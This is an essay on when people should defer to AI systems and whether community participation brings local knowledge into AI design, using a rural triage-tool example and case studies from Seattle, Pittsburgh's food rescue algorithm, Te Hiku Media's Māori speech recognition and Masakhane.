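Philosophers have begun to ask when a person should defer to an AI system. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Benjamin Lange (2025) starts from preemptionism, the view that if a source is reliably better than you on some subject, you should replace your own reasons with its verdict, because mixing in your own opinion will make you less accurate. Lange objects that you may know something the system doesn't, and that its good record may make it look infallible. A doctor who gives up their own reasoning for an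 unexplained answer is also left with no reasons.

Lange prefers to treat the system's output as one strong reason among others. In practice, people would defer to a reliable system unless at least one of four things is true:

- The case lies outside the domain where the system has proved itself.
- There is evidence that it makes systematic or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees with it.
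- The user has relevant information that it probably didn't consider.

Suppose a tool correctly judges whether a caller has an emergency 90 percent of the time, and a nurse does so 70 percent of the time. Suppose also that their mistakes are unrelated and that half of the calls are emergencies. The tool is right and the nurse wrong in 0.9 × 0.3 = 27 percent of cases, and the nurse is right and the tool wrong in 0.1 × 0.7 = 7 percent. When they disagree, the tool is therefore right 27 times out of 34, or 79 percent of the time.

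A nurse who had to choose at once should follow the tool, as a preemptionist would advise, but with only 79 percent confidence instead of 90. That lower confidence is a reason to ask a colleague if there is time. If three such nurses independently disagreed with the tool, they would be right in about 59 percent of cases.

Lange's view therefore makes better use of what people know, but his fourth condition is too easy to meet. People often think they have seen a "broken leg", a decisive fact that the tool doesn't account for, and overriding the tool helps only if it adds more knowledge than noise. Lange also hopes his approach will keep experts in practice, though someone who defers by default may get little practice. His first condition seems the most useful. Nobody had tested the caesium model on peat, so officials had no good reason to defer to it in Cumbria.

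Deference also concerns only what to believe. A nurse may accept a tool's estimate that a caller has a 4 percent chance of an emergency and still not know whether that is high enough to justify sending an ambulance.

### A triage tool for a rural district

Suppose a public health board runs a telephone line where nurses decide how urgently callers need care. The district has one hospital, two ambulances and a remote valley. A vendor offers a tool, developed from records of city calls, that estimates each caller's chance of having an emergency. The board faces six choices.

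| Choice | Who has relevant knowledge | Who should decide, and on what ground |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to build it | Nurses, ambulance crews, people who have stopped calling | The board (authority), after hearing residents (stake) |
| What to predict | Patients, clinicians, statisticians | The board and residents for the aim (authority, stake); clinicians and statisticians for the measure (knowledge) |
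| Which data to trust | Nurses, records staff, statisticians | Nurses and statisticians together (knowledge) |
| Where to set the threshold | Ambulance crews, statisticians | The board (authority), after hearing those who would wait longest (stake) |
| How to test it | Statisticians, nurses | Independent testers for the method (knowledge); the board for the pass mark (authority) |
| Who may override it | The nurse on the call | The nurse (knowledge), under rules the board sets (authority) |

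**Whether to build it.** *Which Humans?* (2025) advises starting from the problem instead of assuming that AI is the solution. The nurses might say they can already tell which calls are urgent but often have no ambulance to send. In that case, a third ambulance would help more than a tool. The vendor knows what the tool can do but wants to sell it, so the board needs other advice. *Deciding how to respond* (2025) recommends consulting experts who don't work for the developer and letting affected people volunteer through an open invitation.

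An open invitation has the problem Táíwò describes. Suppose 10 percent of adults have no car and are one-fifth as likely as others to come to a meeting. They will make up about 2 percent of attendees, and about 64 percent of 20-person meetings will include none of them. A standpoint theorist would want the board to start with these people, and Táíwò would presumably add that someone has to find them.

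Hospital admission within a day of the call is the easiest outcome to predict because it is in the records. But someone with pneumonia and no car may stay at home and count as a non-emergency. Clinicians could suggest a better measure, such as death or emergency treatment within a week, but they can't settle whether the service should also aim to relieve pain or fear. Collins and Evans would leave the aim to politics and the measure to experts. Wynne would probably reply that if the vendor's contract already specifies hospital admissions, the contract has settled the aim before anyone discussed it. The board could largely avoid this by discussing the aim before it buys anything.

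**Which data to trust.** The nurses might say that farming families put off calling during lambing, so few calls in April doesn't mean that few people are ill. Officials in Cumbria missed a similar seasonal pattern during the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic. A local worker quoted in *The Health and Social Consequences of the 2001 Foot and Mouth Epidemic* recalled that officials searched by helicopter in May for half a million sheep that didn't exist, because they were using a count from a previous June, when there are many more sheep on the farms. In the triage case, statisticians could check what the nurses say by visiting a random sample of households, including some that never called.

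Let p be the chance that the caller has an emergency, F the harm of a needless ambulance trip, and M the harm of not sending an ambulance to an emergency. Sending one is better if p × M > (1 − p) × F, which means p must be above a threshold of F / (F + M).

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that it is hard to find out what non-experts want when a decision is technical. Few residents could name a threshold, but the board could ask how many needless trips they would accept to avoid missing one emergency. If they say 49, the threshold is 1/50, or 2 percent. But ambulance crews know that a trip to the valley takes six times as long as a trip in town. If a needless trip there does six times the harm, the valley's threshold is 6/55, or about 11 percent.

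People in the valley would then have to be more than five times as likely to have an emergency before they got an ambulance. A statistician can estimate how many more emergencies the district would miss if it used one threshold everywhere, but that estimate can't settle whether fairness to the valley is worth missing them. A vote might be unfair to the valley because the town would outvote it. Standpoint theory gives the valley's residents priority on what it is like to wait there, but doesn't show that their judgment about this tradeoff should prevail.

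The board could test the tool by running it for a year without showing nurses its scores, then comparing the scores with what happened to the callers. Suppose there are 100 emergencies, ten of them in the valley, and the tool's true detection rate is 90 percent. The board's estimate of that rate will typically be off by three percentage points for the district but by more than nine for the valley, so the tool could be much worse in the valley without the board noticing. Residents and nurses might report missed emergencies sooner, though their reports wouldn't give an error rate. Nurses should also see the test plan in advance so they can point out problems, as the farmers could have done about the fences if the scientists had listened to them.

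A nurse can hear that a caller is struggling to breathe, or may know that the road to the valley has flooded. A missed emergency does much more harm than a needless trip, so the board might let nurses override the tool on their own to raise a call's urgency, but require a second opinion to lower it. The board should also record how the overrides turn out.

If the records show that nurses make decisions worse by overriding the tool, a preemptionist would end the overrides. Lange would probably still allow them in cases outside the tool's proven domain, such as a new disease. Either way, a competent adult who understands the risk can refuse the ambulance, even if the tool's and the nurse's assessments are both more accurate than their own.

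## Do participation and community control bring local knowledge in?

The rural health board could hold its meetings, hear about lambing season and flooded roads, and still buy the vendor's tool unchanged. To judge whether participation brings local knowledge in, we need to know what developers did differently because people took part. Researchers on two American projects, in Seattle and Pittsburgh, kept records good enough to show this.

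### A toolkit for activists in Seattle

In 2017 Seattle strengthened a surveillance law, requiring the city to publish a list of its surveillance technologies, report on each one and invite public comment. Researchers at the University of Washington found that the staff who carried out the law didn't think any of these technologies were algorithmic, although several used machine learning. The researchers decided to make a toolkit to help people recognise and question algorithmic systems.

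The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit began as a plan for a guide and a checklist of warning signs for policymakers. The project's main partner was the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Washington, a civil rights organisation. *An Action-Oriented AI Policy Toolkit for Technology Audits* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2021) also names as partners Densho, which preserves the history of the wartime incarceration of Japanese Americans, and the state's branch of the Council on American-Islamic Relations. *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* (Katell, Young and colleagues, 2019) records what these groups changed and when.

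| 2019 | What the researchers heard | What they changed |
|---|---|---|
| February | Partners wanted a part in the whole process | They added design sessions throughout, instead of relying on panels near the end |
| June | The ACLU wanted help for activists | They wrote for community organisers instead of policymakers |
| June | Partners described how they try to influence the city | They aimed the toolkit at the public comment period |
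| July | The drafts were too technical | They cut machine-learning concepts and asked more about use, such as whether operators know how accurate a system is |
| August | Panels of activists found the drafts hard to use | They made the toolkit shorter and said more about harm |

The team also turned the checklist into questions that its new audience could put to officials. According to the project's website at the UW eScience Institute, an activist who knows little about government technology can't be expected to evaluate a system. The partners had supplied local knowledge about how the city makes decisions and when a resident can influence them. The data scientists who checked the drafts preferred precise technical descriptions that overwhelmed the organisers.

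The team also built a demonstration of face recognition errors, then worried it implied that a more accurate system would be fine. So they added statements from people who objected even to accurate face recognition.

This is good evidence that participation can change a design, because Krafft and colleagues recorded both what they heard and what they did about it, but it doesn't show that the toolkit changed any decision in Seattle. They surveyed activists before and after they read the toolkit, which could measure whether the activists felt readier to testify but not whether they persuaded a council. The researchers also lacked time to meet every group in the ACLU's coalition, so some groups had more influence than others, and they could not find money to translate the toolkit into other languages.

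The ACLU published the toolkit in June 2020, according to the UW eScience Institute. Looking back on the project in *Toward situated interventions for algorithmic equity*, Katell and colleagues (2020) concluded that community organisations get more value from localised materials than from materials meant to scale. Krafft and colleagues still hoped that people elsewhere would use the toolkit. Both views could be right about different parts of the toolkit. "How often is this system wrong?" is a good question in any city, but advice on when to ask it depends on the city's rules.

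### Voting on where the food goes

In Pittsburgh, the nonprofit 412 Food Rescue collects surplus food from shops and other donors. A dispatcher chooses an organisation to receive each donation, such as a food pantry, and a volunteer drives it there. On busy days each dispatcher had more than 100 donations to place and often chose whichever organisation was convenient, so 20 percent of the recipient organisations got 70 percent of the donations. For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues spent a year helping people involved in the service design an algorithm to recommend recipients.

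The main difficulty was a tradeoff between distance and need. Donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers time but may neglect poorer neighbourhoods.

The researchers recruited three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. Fifteen of these 23 finished every individual session. All but one were white. The people who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues reasoned that these clients rarely know how the service works, and the nonprofit had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations represented their interests. But clients may know things that staff don't, such as which foods they have no way to cook.

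From earlier interviews, the researchers chose eight factors, including travel time, the local poverty rate and the number of weeks since an organisation last received food. Each participant then looked at 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and chose one from each pair. A program used these choices to estimate how much weight the person gave to each factor. Participant i's model gives a recipient the score

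sᵢ = βᵢ₁x₁ + βᵢ₂x₂ + … + βᵢ₈x₈

where each x is a factor, such as travel time, and each β is the weight the participant seems to give it.

Participants could also write a scoring rule themselves. The researchers then tested each person's handwritten rule and learned model on 50 new pairs. Among the 14 people with full results, the learned model matched an average of 83 percent of their choices and the handwritten rule matched 78 percent. Ten of the 15 who finished preferred the learned model. A shelter director kept his own rule, although it matched 76 percent of his choices and the learned model matched 90 percent. He thought policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case decisions.

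One staff member's two models had different priorities. The rule she wrote by hand favoured poor areas, while her choices between pairs gave more weight to travel time because they reminded her of daily operations. Lee and colleagues suggest that how she was asked affected her answer. If so, researchers can't collect people's values as simply as they might collect facts about roads.

For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the possible recipients, and the algorithm combines the rankings by the Borda rule. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none. Participants thought that some groups should count for more, and on average they gave staff 46 percent of the votes, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. Suppose that each group agrees internally about three pantries, A, B and C:

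| Group | Votes | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | A, B, C |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | B, C, A |
| Volunteers | 19 | B, A, C |
| Donors | 11 | A, B, C |

Pantry A gets 133 points, B gets 143 and C gets 24, so B wins, although groups with 57 of the 100 votes prefer A. If C were closed that day, A would beat B by 57 to 43. The Borda rule favours options that nobody ranks very low, which may suit a charity, but an option with no chance of winning can change which of the other two wins. Participants discussed the rule and generally liked it, but the researchers had chosen it, and some participants had trouble thinking of an alternative. As with Shapley values, the rule's mathematical properties don't show that it suits a particular use.

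### What the food algorithm achieved

Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with the dispatchers'.

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (0 = all equal, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
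| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread donations more evenly and sent more to poor areas, without longer drives. But choosing recipients at random produced an inequality score of 32, so distributing donations more equally doesn't require anyone's knowledge. The better results on poverty and distance are more impressive, but the simulation included only some of the constraints that dispatchers face. For example, a dispatcher may have skipped a nearby pantry because its fridge was full.

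The comparison also tests an algorithm against dispatchers, so it doesn't show whether participation made the algorithm better. An engineer who had never met the participants might have done just as well with a formula based on distance and poverty.

New local knowledge emerged most clearly when participants compared their models. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but the volunteers' models varied widely. One staff member wondered whether she had mostly been hearing from people who complained. Participants generally trusted the algorithm and the nonprofit more afterwards, but one volunteer trusted the nonprofit less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty. Her lower trust may have been reasonable, since she had learned something true about the organisation.

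### How much power participants get

The Seattle and Pittsburgh projects gave participants more influence than most projects do. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) reviewed 80 papers that describe participatory work on AI and interviewed 12 of the researchers. They describe a range from consulting people about their preferences to letting them own the project, including how its decisions are made.

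In all 80 projects, participants influenced the user interface, such as how the system explains its outputs. They helped shape the system's purpose in only eight projects. In eight projects, they had a say in the model itself, such as what it should optimise or where to set a threshold. Project leaders chose most participants in 74 projects, and community members took part from beginning to end in three. Of the 68 projects that asked people about their preferences or values, 57 asked only once.

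None of the 80 projects let participants decide against using AI. This partly reflects how Delgado and colleagues chose the papers, since a project that participants stopped would rarely become a paper about designing an AI system. The figures on purpose and models are better evidence of participants' limited power, because a published project could have given people a say in those.

Many of the researchers wanted to do more but lacked the time or money. One said that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours" and argued that this was better than nothing. It probably is for some purposes. Two hours with a Nepali speaker in Ohio would have been enough to learn that people text in Latin letters, but not for residents to decide whether the city should spend its money on translation software or interpreters. The vendor could still have advertised the product as participatory after those two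 hours.

Some projects save time by using stand-ins for participants. One interviewee had participants train models to decide for them, because nobody can vote a hundred times a day. This is a sensible way to apply views people have already formed, but a model with eight factors can't account for changes a person can notice, such as a bridge closing or a pantry getting a new manager.

### Participation as work and as cover

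In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn against "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses participation to make a project look fairer than it is. They point out that billions of people already take part in machine learning by labelling pictures, correcting errors and clicking through tests that prove they aren't robots, often without pay or any idea that they are helping to train a model. Sloane and colleagues want companies to treat this as work by asking for consent and paying those who agree. They distinguish participation as work from short-term consultation and from long partnerships that aim at justice.

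Sloane and colleagues see a conflict between participation and scale. A company that wants to sell a product in many places hopes each new customer will add little cost. If it consults people in the first city and then sells the product in fifty others, that advice becomes less and less relevant, but consulting people everywhere is expensive. They conclude that companies have to budget for participation in each new setting. They go further and say it appears impossible to design genuinely just machine-learning products under capitalism. The argument about cost doesn't establish that, since a company could pay for more consultation if its customers or the law required it.

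The history of participation gives other reasons for caution. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) quotes a French poster from 1968 that conjugates "to participate", starting with "I participate" and "you participate" and ending with "they profit". In the 1920s, British colonial officials ruled parts of Africa through local chiefs and customs, and presented this as participation. In the 1970s, Scandinavian researchers worked with employees to give them more control over new technology at work, but American companies then adopted similar methods mainly to make better products at lower cost.

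The colonial example shows that including local knowledge can strengthen outside control, since an official who understands a village's customs can govern it more cheaply. Birhane and colleagues therefore ask who benefits from participation, and they doubt that it can replace democratic government and regulation. They don't want researchers to abandon participation. Several of them worked at Google or DeepMind, where participatory methods could influence widely used products.

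*From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) looks at people who try to manage these differences in power. It calls them brokers because they work between participants and developers. They resemble the go-betweens that Collins and Evans recommended for the scientists and sheep farmers in Cumbria. A broker paid by the developer might find it awkward to report that participants don't want the system.

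### Participation in general-purpose models

A charity in Pittsburgh that designs an algorithm for its own deliveries can tell fairly easily whom to invite, but a large language model may affect almost anyone, in ways its developer hasn't thought of. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) examines this difficulty for foundation models, which are large models that other developers adapt for many uses. If a company asks a few thousand people how such a model should behave, their answers will tend to be general, because nobody knows which hospital or newsroom will use it.

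The paper proposes adding participation closer to where a model is used. Its framework keeps the general model as a foundation and puts a "subfloor" on top, where people in one field, such as health care, agree on shared data, rules and tools. At the "surface", the people affected by a particular application help shape it. For example, a group of rural clinics could agree once on how to test any triage tool, and each district could then choose its own threshold.

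This is a practical way to avoid repeating the same work in every clinic, but the developer of the foundation still controls a lot that matters on the surface. Officials in the Ohio city had no access to the translation model or its training data, so even an excellent meeting with Nepali speakers might have produced only a list of requests.

### Māori speech recognition

Some communities avoid this dependence by building systems themselves. Klein and D'Ignazio (2024), in *Data Feminism for AI*, mention Indigenous-led researchers in New Zealand who are building speech recognition for te reo Māori, the Māori language. The best-known group is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north that has an archive of recordings of elders.

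In 2018 Te Hiku asked people to read Māori sentences aloud. About 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of speech in ten days. A company would have struggled to do this as quickly, because many people contributed out of loyalty to the language and trust in Te Hiku. In early 2024 the chip company NVIDIA reported that Te Hiku's system transcribed te reo with 92 percent accuracy, and speech that mixes te reo and English with 82 percent.

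Te Hiku describes itself as the guardian of the recordings, not their owner. Under its licence, others need permission to use the data, and the benefits should go back to Māori. Te Hiku turned down an American company that wanted to pay for recordings. In 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech model covering nearly 100 languages, including Māori. People at Te Hiku objected that nobody had asked Māori whether OpenAI could train it on their speech.

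A fair test of the two approaches would have both systems transcribe the same recordings, including conversations between elders as well as people reading aloud. Te Hiku's 92 percent doesn't show which approach is more accurate, since accuracy depends heavily on the speaker and the microphone. Large models have also improved a great deal since 2024. If a general model proved more accurate, Te Hiku would lose one reason to build its own, but it would still have a claim to control the recordings, because that claim rests on a stake in the language rather than on the quality of its model.

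Te Hiku's system also depends on general methods. Its first version used free software from Mozilla, and later versions used NVIDIA's tools. The local parts were the speech, the knowledge of how elders pronounce words, and the rules for using the data.

### Translation for African languages

Masakhane, a network started in 2019, does similar work on a larger scale. Its name means roughly "we build together" in isiZulu, and its members are mostly African researchers who work on software for African languages. In 2020 they published translation results for more than 30 languages and had people check the quality for about a third of them. Some contributors had no formal training in the field, but they could find texts, translate sentences and notice errors in a language that perhaps nobody at a large company speaks.

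A later study of 16 African languages, which involved many Masakhane members, found that the best approach was to fine-tune a large multilingual translation model on a few thousand good sentences. Neither the model nor the sentences worked as well alone. General models had learned a lot about translation that carried over to Yoruba or Hausa, and speakers supplied what the models lacked. This is direct evidence that general methods and local knowledge need not compete, at least in translation.

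Unlike Te Hiku, Masakhane shares much of its data openly, so other African researchers can use it, but so can large companies. A community that wants the best translation as soon as possible may prefer this, while one that worries about outsiders profiting from its language may prefer a licence like Te Hiku's and accept slower progress. Masakhane's members tend to be educated people with internet access, so elite capture is possible here too. A researcher in Lagos may speak the same language as a farmer 300 kilometres away but not know the farmer's words for crop diseases.

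### Can federated learning reconcile scale and local control?

Federated learning is a method for training one model on data that stays in many places. A central server sends the same model to every hospital, for example. Each hospital trains it on its own patients and returns the adjusted model, but not the records. The server then averages what it receives and sends out the result for another round. In the simplest version, the new model is

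w = Σ (nₖ / n) wₖ

where wₖ is the model from hospital k, nₖ is its number of patients and n is the total.

This protects records better than sending them to a company, though someone can sometimes work out private details from the adjusted models. It also respects a community's wish to keep its data at home. But the averaging can leave the community's knowledge with very little influence. Suppose the "model" is a single number, the chance that a drug makes someone ill. A town hospital with 975 patients finds a rate of 10 percent, and a valley clinic with 25 finds 20 percent. The average is

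0.975 × 10 + 0.025 × 20 = 10.25 percent

If the valley's patients do react differently, the shared model is wrong for them by almost ten points. The clinic could go back to its own figure, but a figure based on 25 patients will typically be off by eight points. Engineers can improve on both by adjusting the shared model partway towards the local data, although they still have to decide how far.

Choosing better partners may help more than improving the formula. If ten valley clinics with similar patients formed their own federation, they would have 250 patients between them, and the typical error would fall to about 2.5 points. But somebody has to know which clinics are similar. Doctors and residents might know, and choosing partners would be a good use of that knowledge.

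Federated learning therefore settles where data should be kept, but not who chooses what the model predicts or who owns the result. A federation run by a vendor could still have the drawbacks of a single global aggregator, whereas clinics that ran their own could vote to stop.

### Feminist principles and design workshops

Klein and D'Ignazio offer principles instead of a technique. They adapt seven from their earlier book on data science, such as examining power and considering context, and suggest two more on consent and the environment. Their most useful example is a tool that D'Ignazio designed with activists in the Americas who record feminicides, the gender-related killings of women and girls. The activists spend many hours reading news reports, so the tool uses a model to find relevant articles.

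The activists did not want to automate the whole process. No single definition of feminicide worked everywhere, and they considered reading and recording each case a way to honour the woman who had died. The tool therefore finds articles and leaves the rest to people. This is a rare case of people anticipating erosion and designing against it, since the activists keep practising the part of the work they value. Klein and D'Ignazio say that human rights groups around the world have taken up the tool and that many tools made without consultation have no users, but they give no figures for either claim.

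Their principle of pluralism is harder to accept as stated. It calls for combining many perspectives, with "priority given to local, Indigenous, and experiential ways of knowing". That priority made sense for the activists, who knew the work far better than any engineer. But as a general rule, it doesn't account for which subject a person knows about.

*Feminist epistemology for machine learning systems design* (Klumbytė, Piehl and Draude, 2023) describes workshops that turned four feminist concepts into exercises, one a day. For Haraway's situated knowledges, participants asked which communities they felt accountable to. For "diffraction", they examined how a system they were designing related to the institutions around it. They also worked with symbolic figures, such as Haraway's cyborg, and wrote stories from viewpoints that the usual account leaves out. The storytelling exercise draws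 on the historian Saidiya Hartman's writing about enslaved people whose voices are missing from archives.

The participants designed imaginary systems, so the workshops can't show whether such exercises improve real ones. The exercises may well help designers notice an assumption, but imagining an absent person's view is very different from asking that person. Cyc's builders also relied on their own sense of what everyone knows. A designer who has written a moving story about a Nepali-speaking caller could still assume that she texts in Devanagari. Klumbytė and colleagues would presumably agree that the exercises should come before meetings with people and not replace them.

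### Deciding not to build

If participants can change everything about a system except whether it exists, they may end up improving something they would have rejected. The Seattle team asked whether face recognition belongs in a democracy at all, however accurate it is. Klein and D'Ignazio likewise want people to be able to reject AI. They praise a study in which patients and health workers described their hopes and fears about a possible chatbot for pregnant people before anyone built it. The study produced a set of values to guide later work.

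Communities often reject a system only after it has been built. Lee and colleagues mention software for scheduling school start times in Boston. Its designers had tried to reduce racial disparities, but it ignored other things that mattered to families, and the city dropped it after they objected. The city could have saved the cost of the software by asking families earlier, though some may not have known what they would object to until they saw a schedule. In *Designing for Proactive Accountability*, Katzman, Green and Dillahunt (2026) argue that marginalised communities usually have little power to address harm until after it occurs. They draw on Detroit's food sovereignty movement to look for ways communities could act beforehand.

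Refusing an algorithm also has drawbacks. If 412 Food Rescue had rejected its algorithm, dispatchers would probably have kept sending most of the food to the same few places. The people who go without are seldom at the meetings where such decisions are made, as the missing clients in Pittsburgh show. A board that lets residents refuse a tool should tell them what will happen instead, and try to find out what absent residents would lose.

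### A comparison with ordinary design

These projects show that participants can contribute facts, change a system's audience and keep part of a job from being automated, but not how often ordinary developers would have reached the same design. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* reports that its community-based assessments exposed flawed assumptions and helped anticipate failures. That is plausible, but a good engineer with a week to visit the site might have found some of the same flaws. To find out how many, researchers would need to assess the same system both ways.

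A simple first test could be to reallocate the food project's 1,760 donations using the same eight factors, all weighted equally. If equal weights did as well on poverty and distance, the participants' weights added little to those results, though they may still have increased trust.

A stronger test would involve perhaps 40 food charities that all want an algorithm. Researchers would randomly assign some to let participants set the algorithm's weights and others to leave that to engineers, and both groups would have the same data, budget and deadline. After a year, researchers could compare wasted food, driving time and how many volunteers had quit. A charity could do well on all three and still deliver food that recipients can't cook, so before the trial starts, researchers should also ask recipients what to measure.
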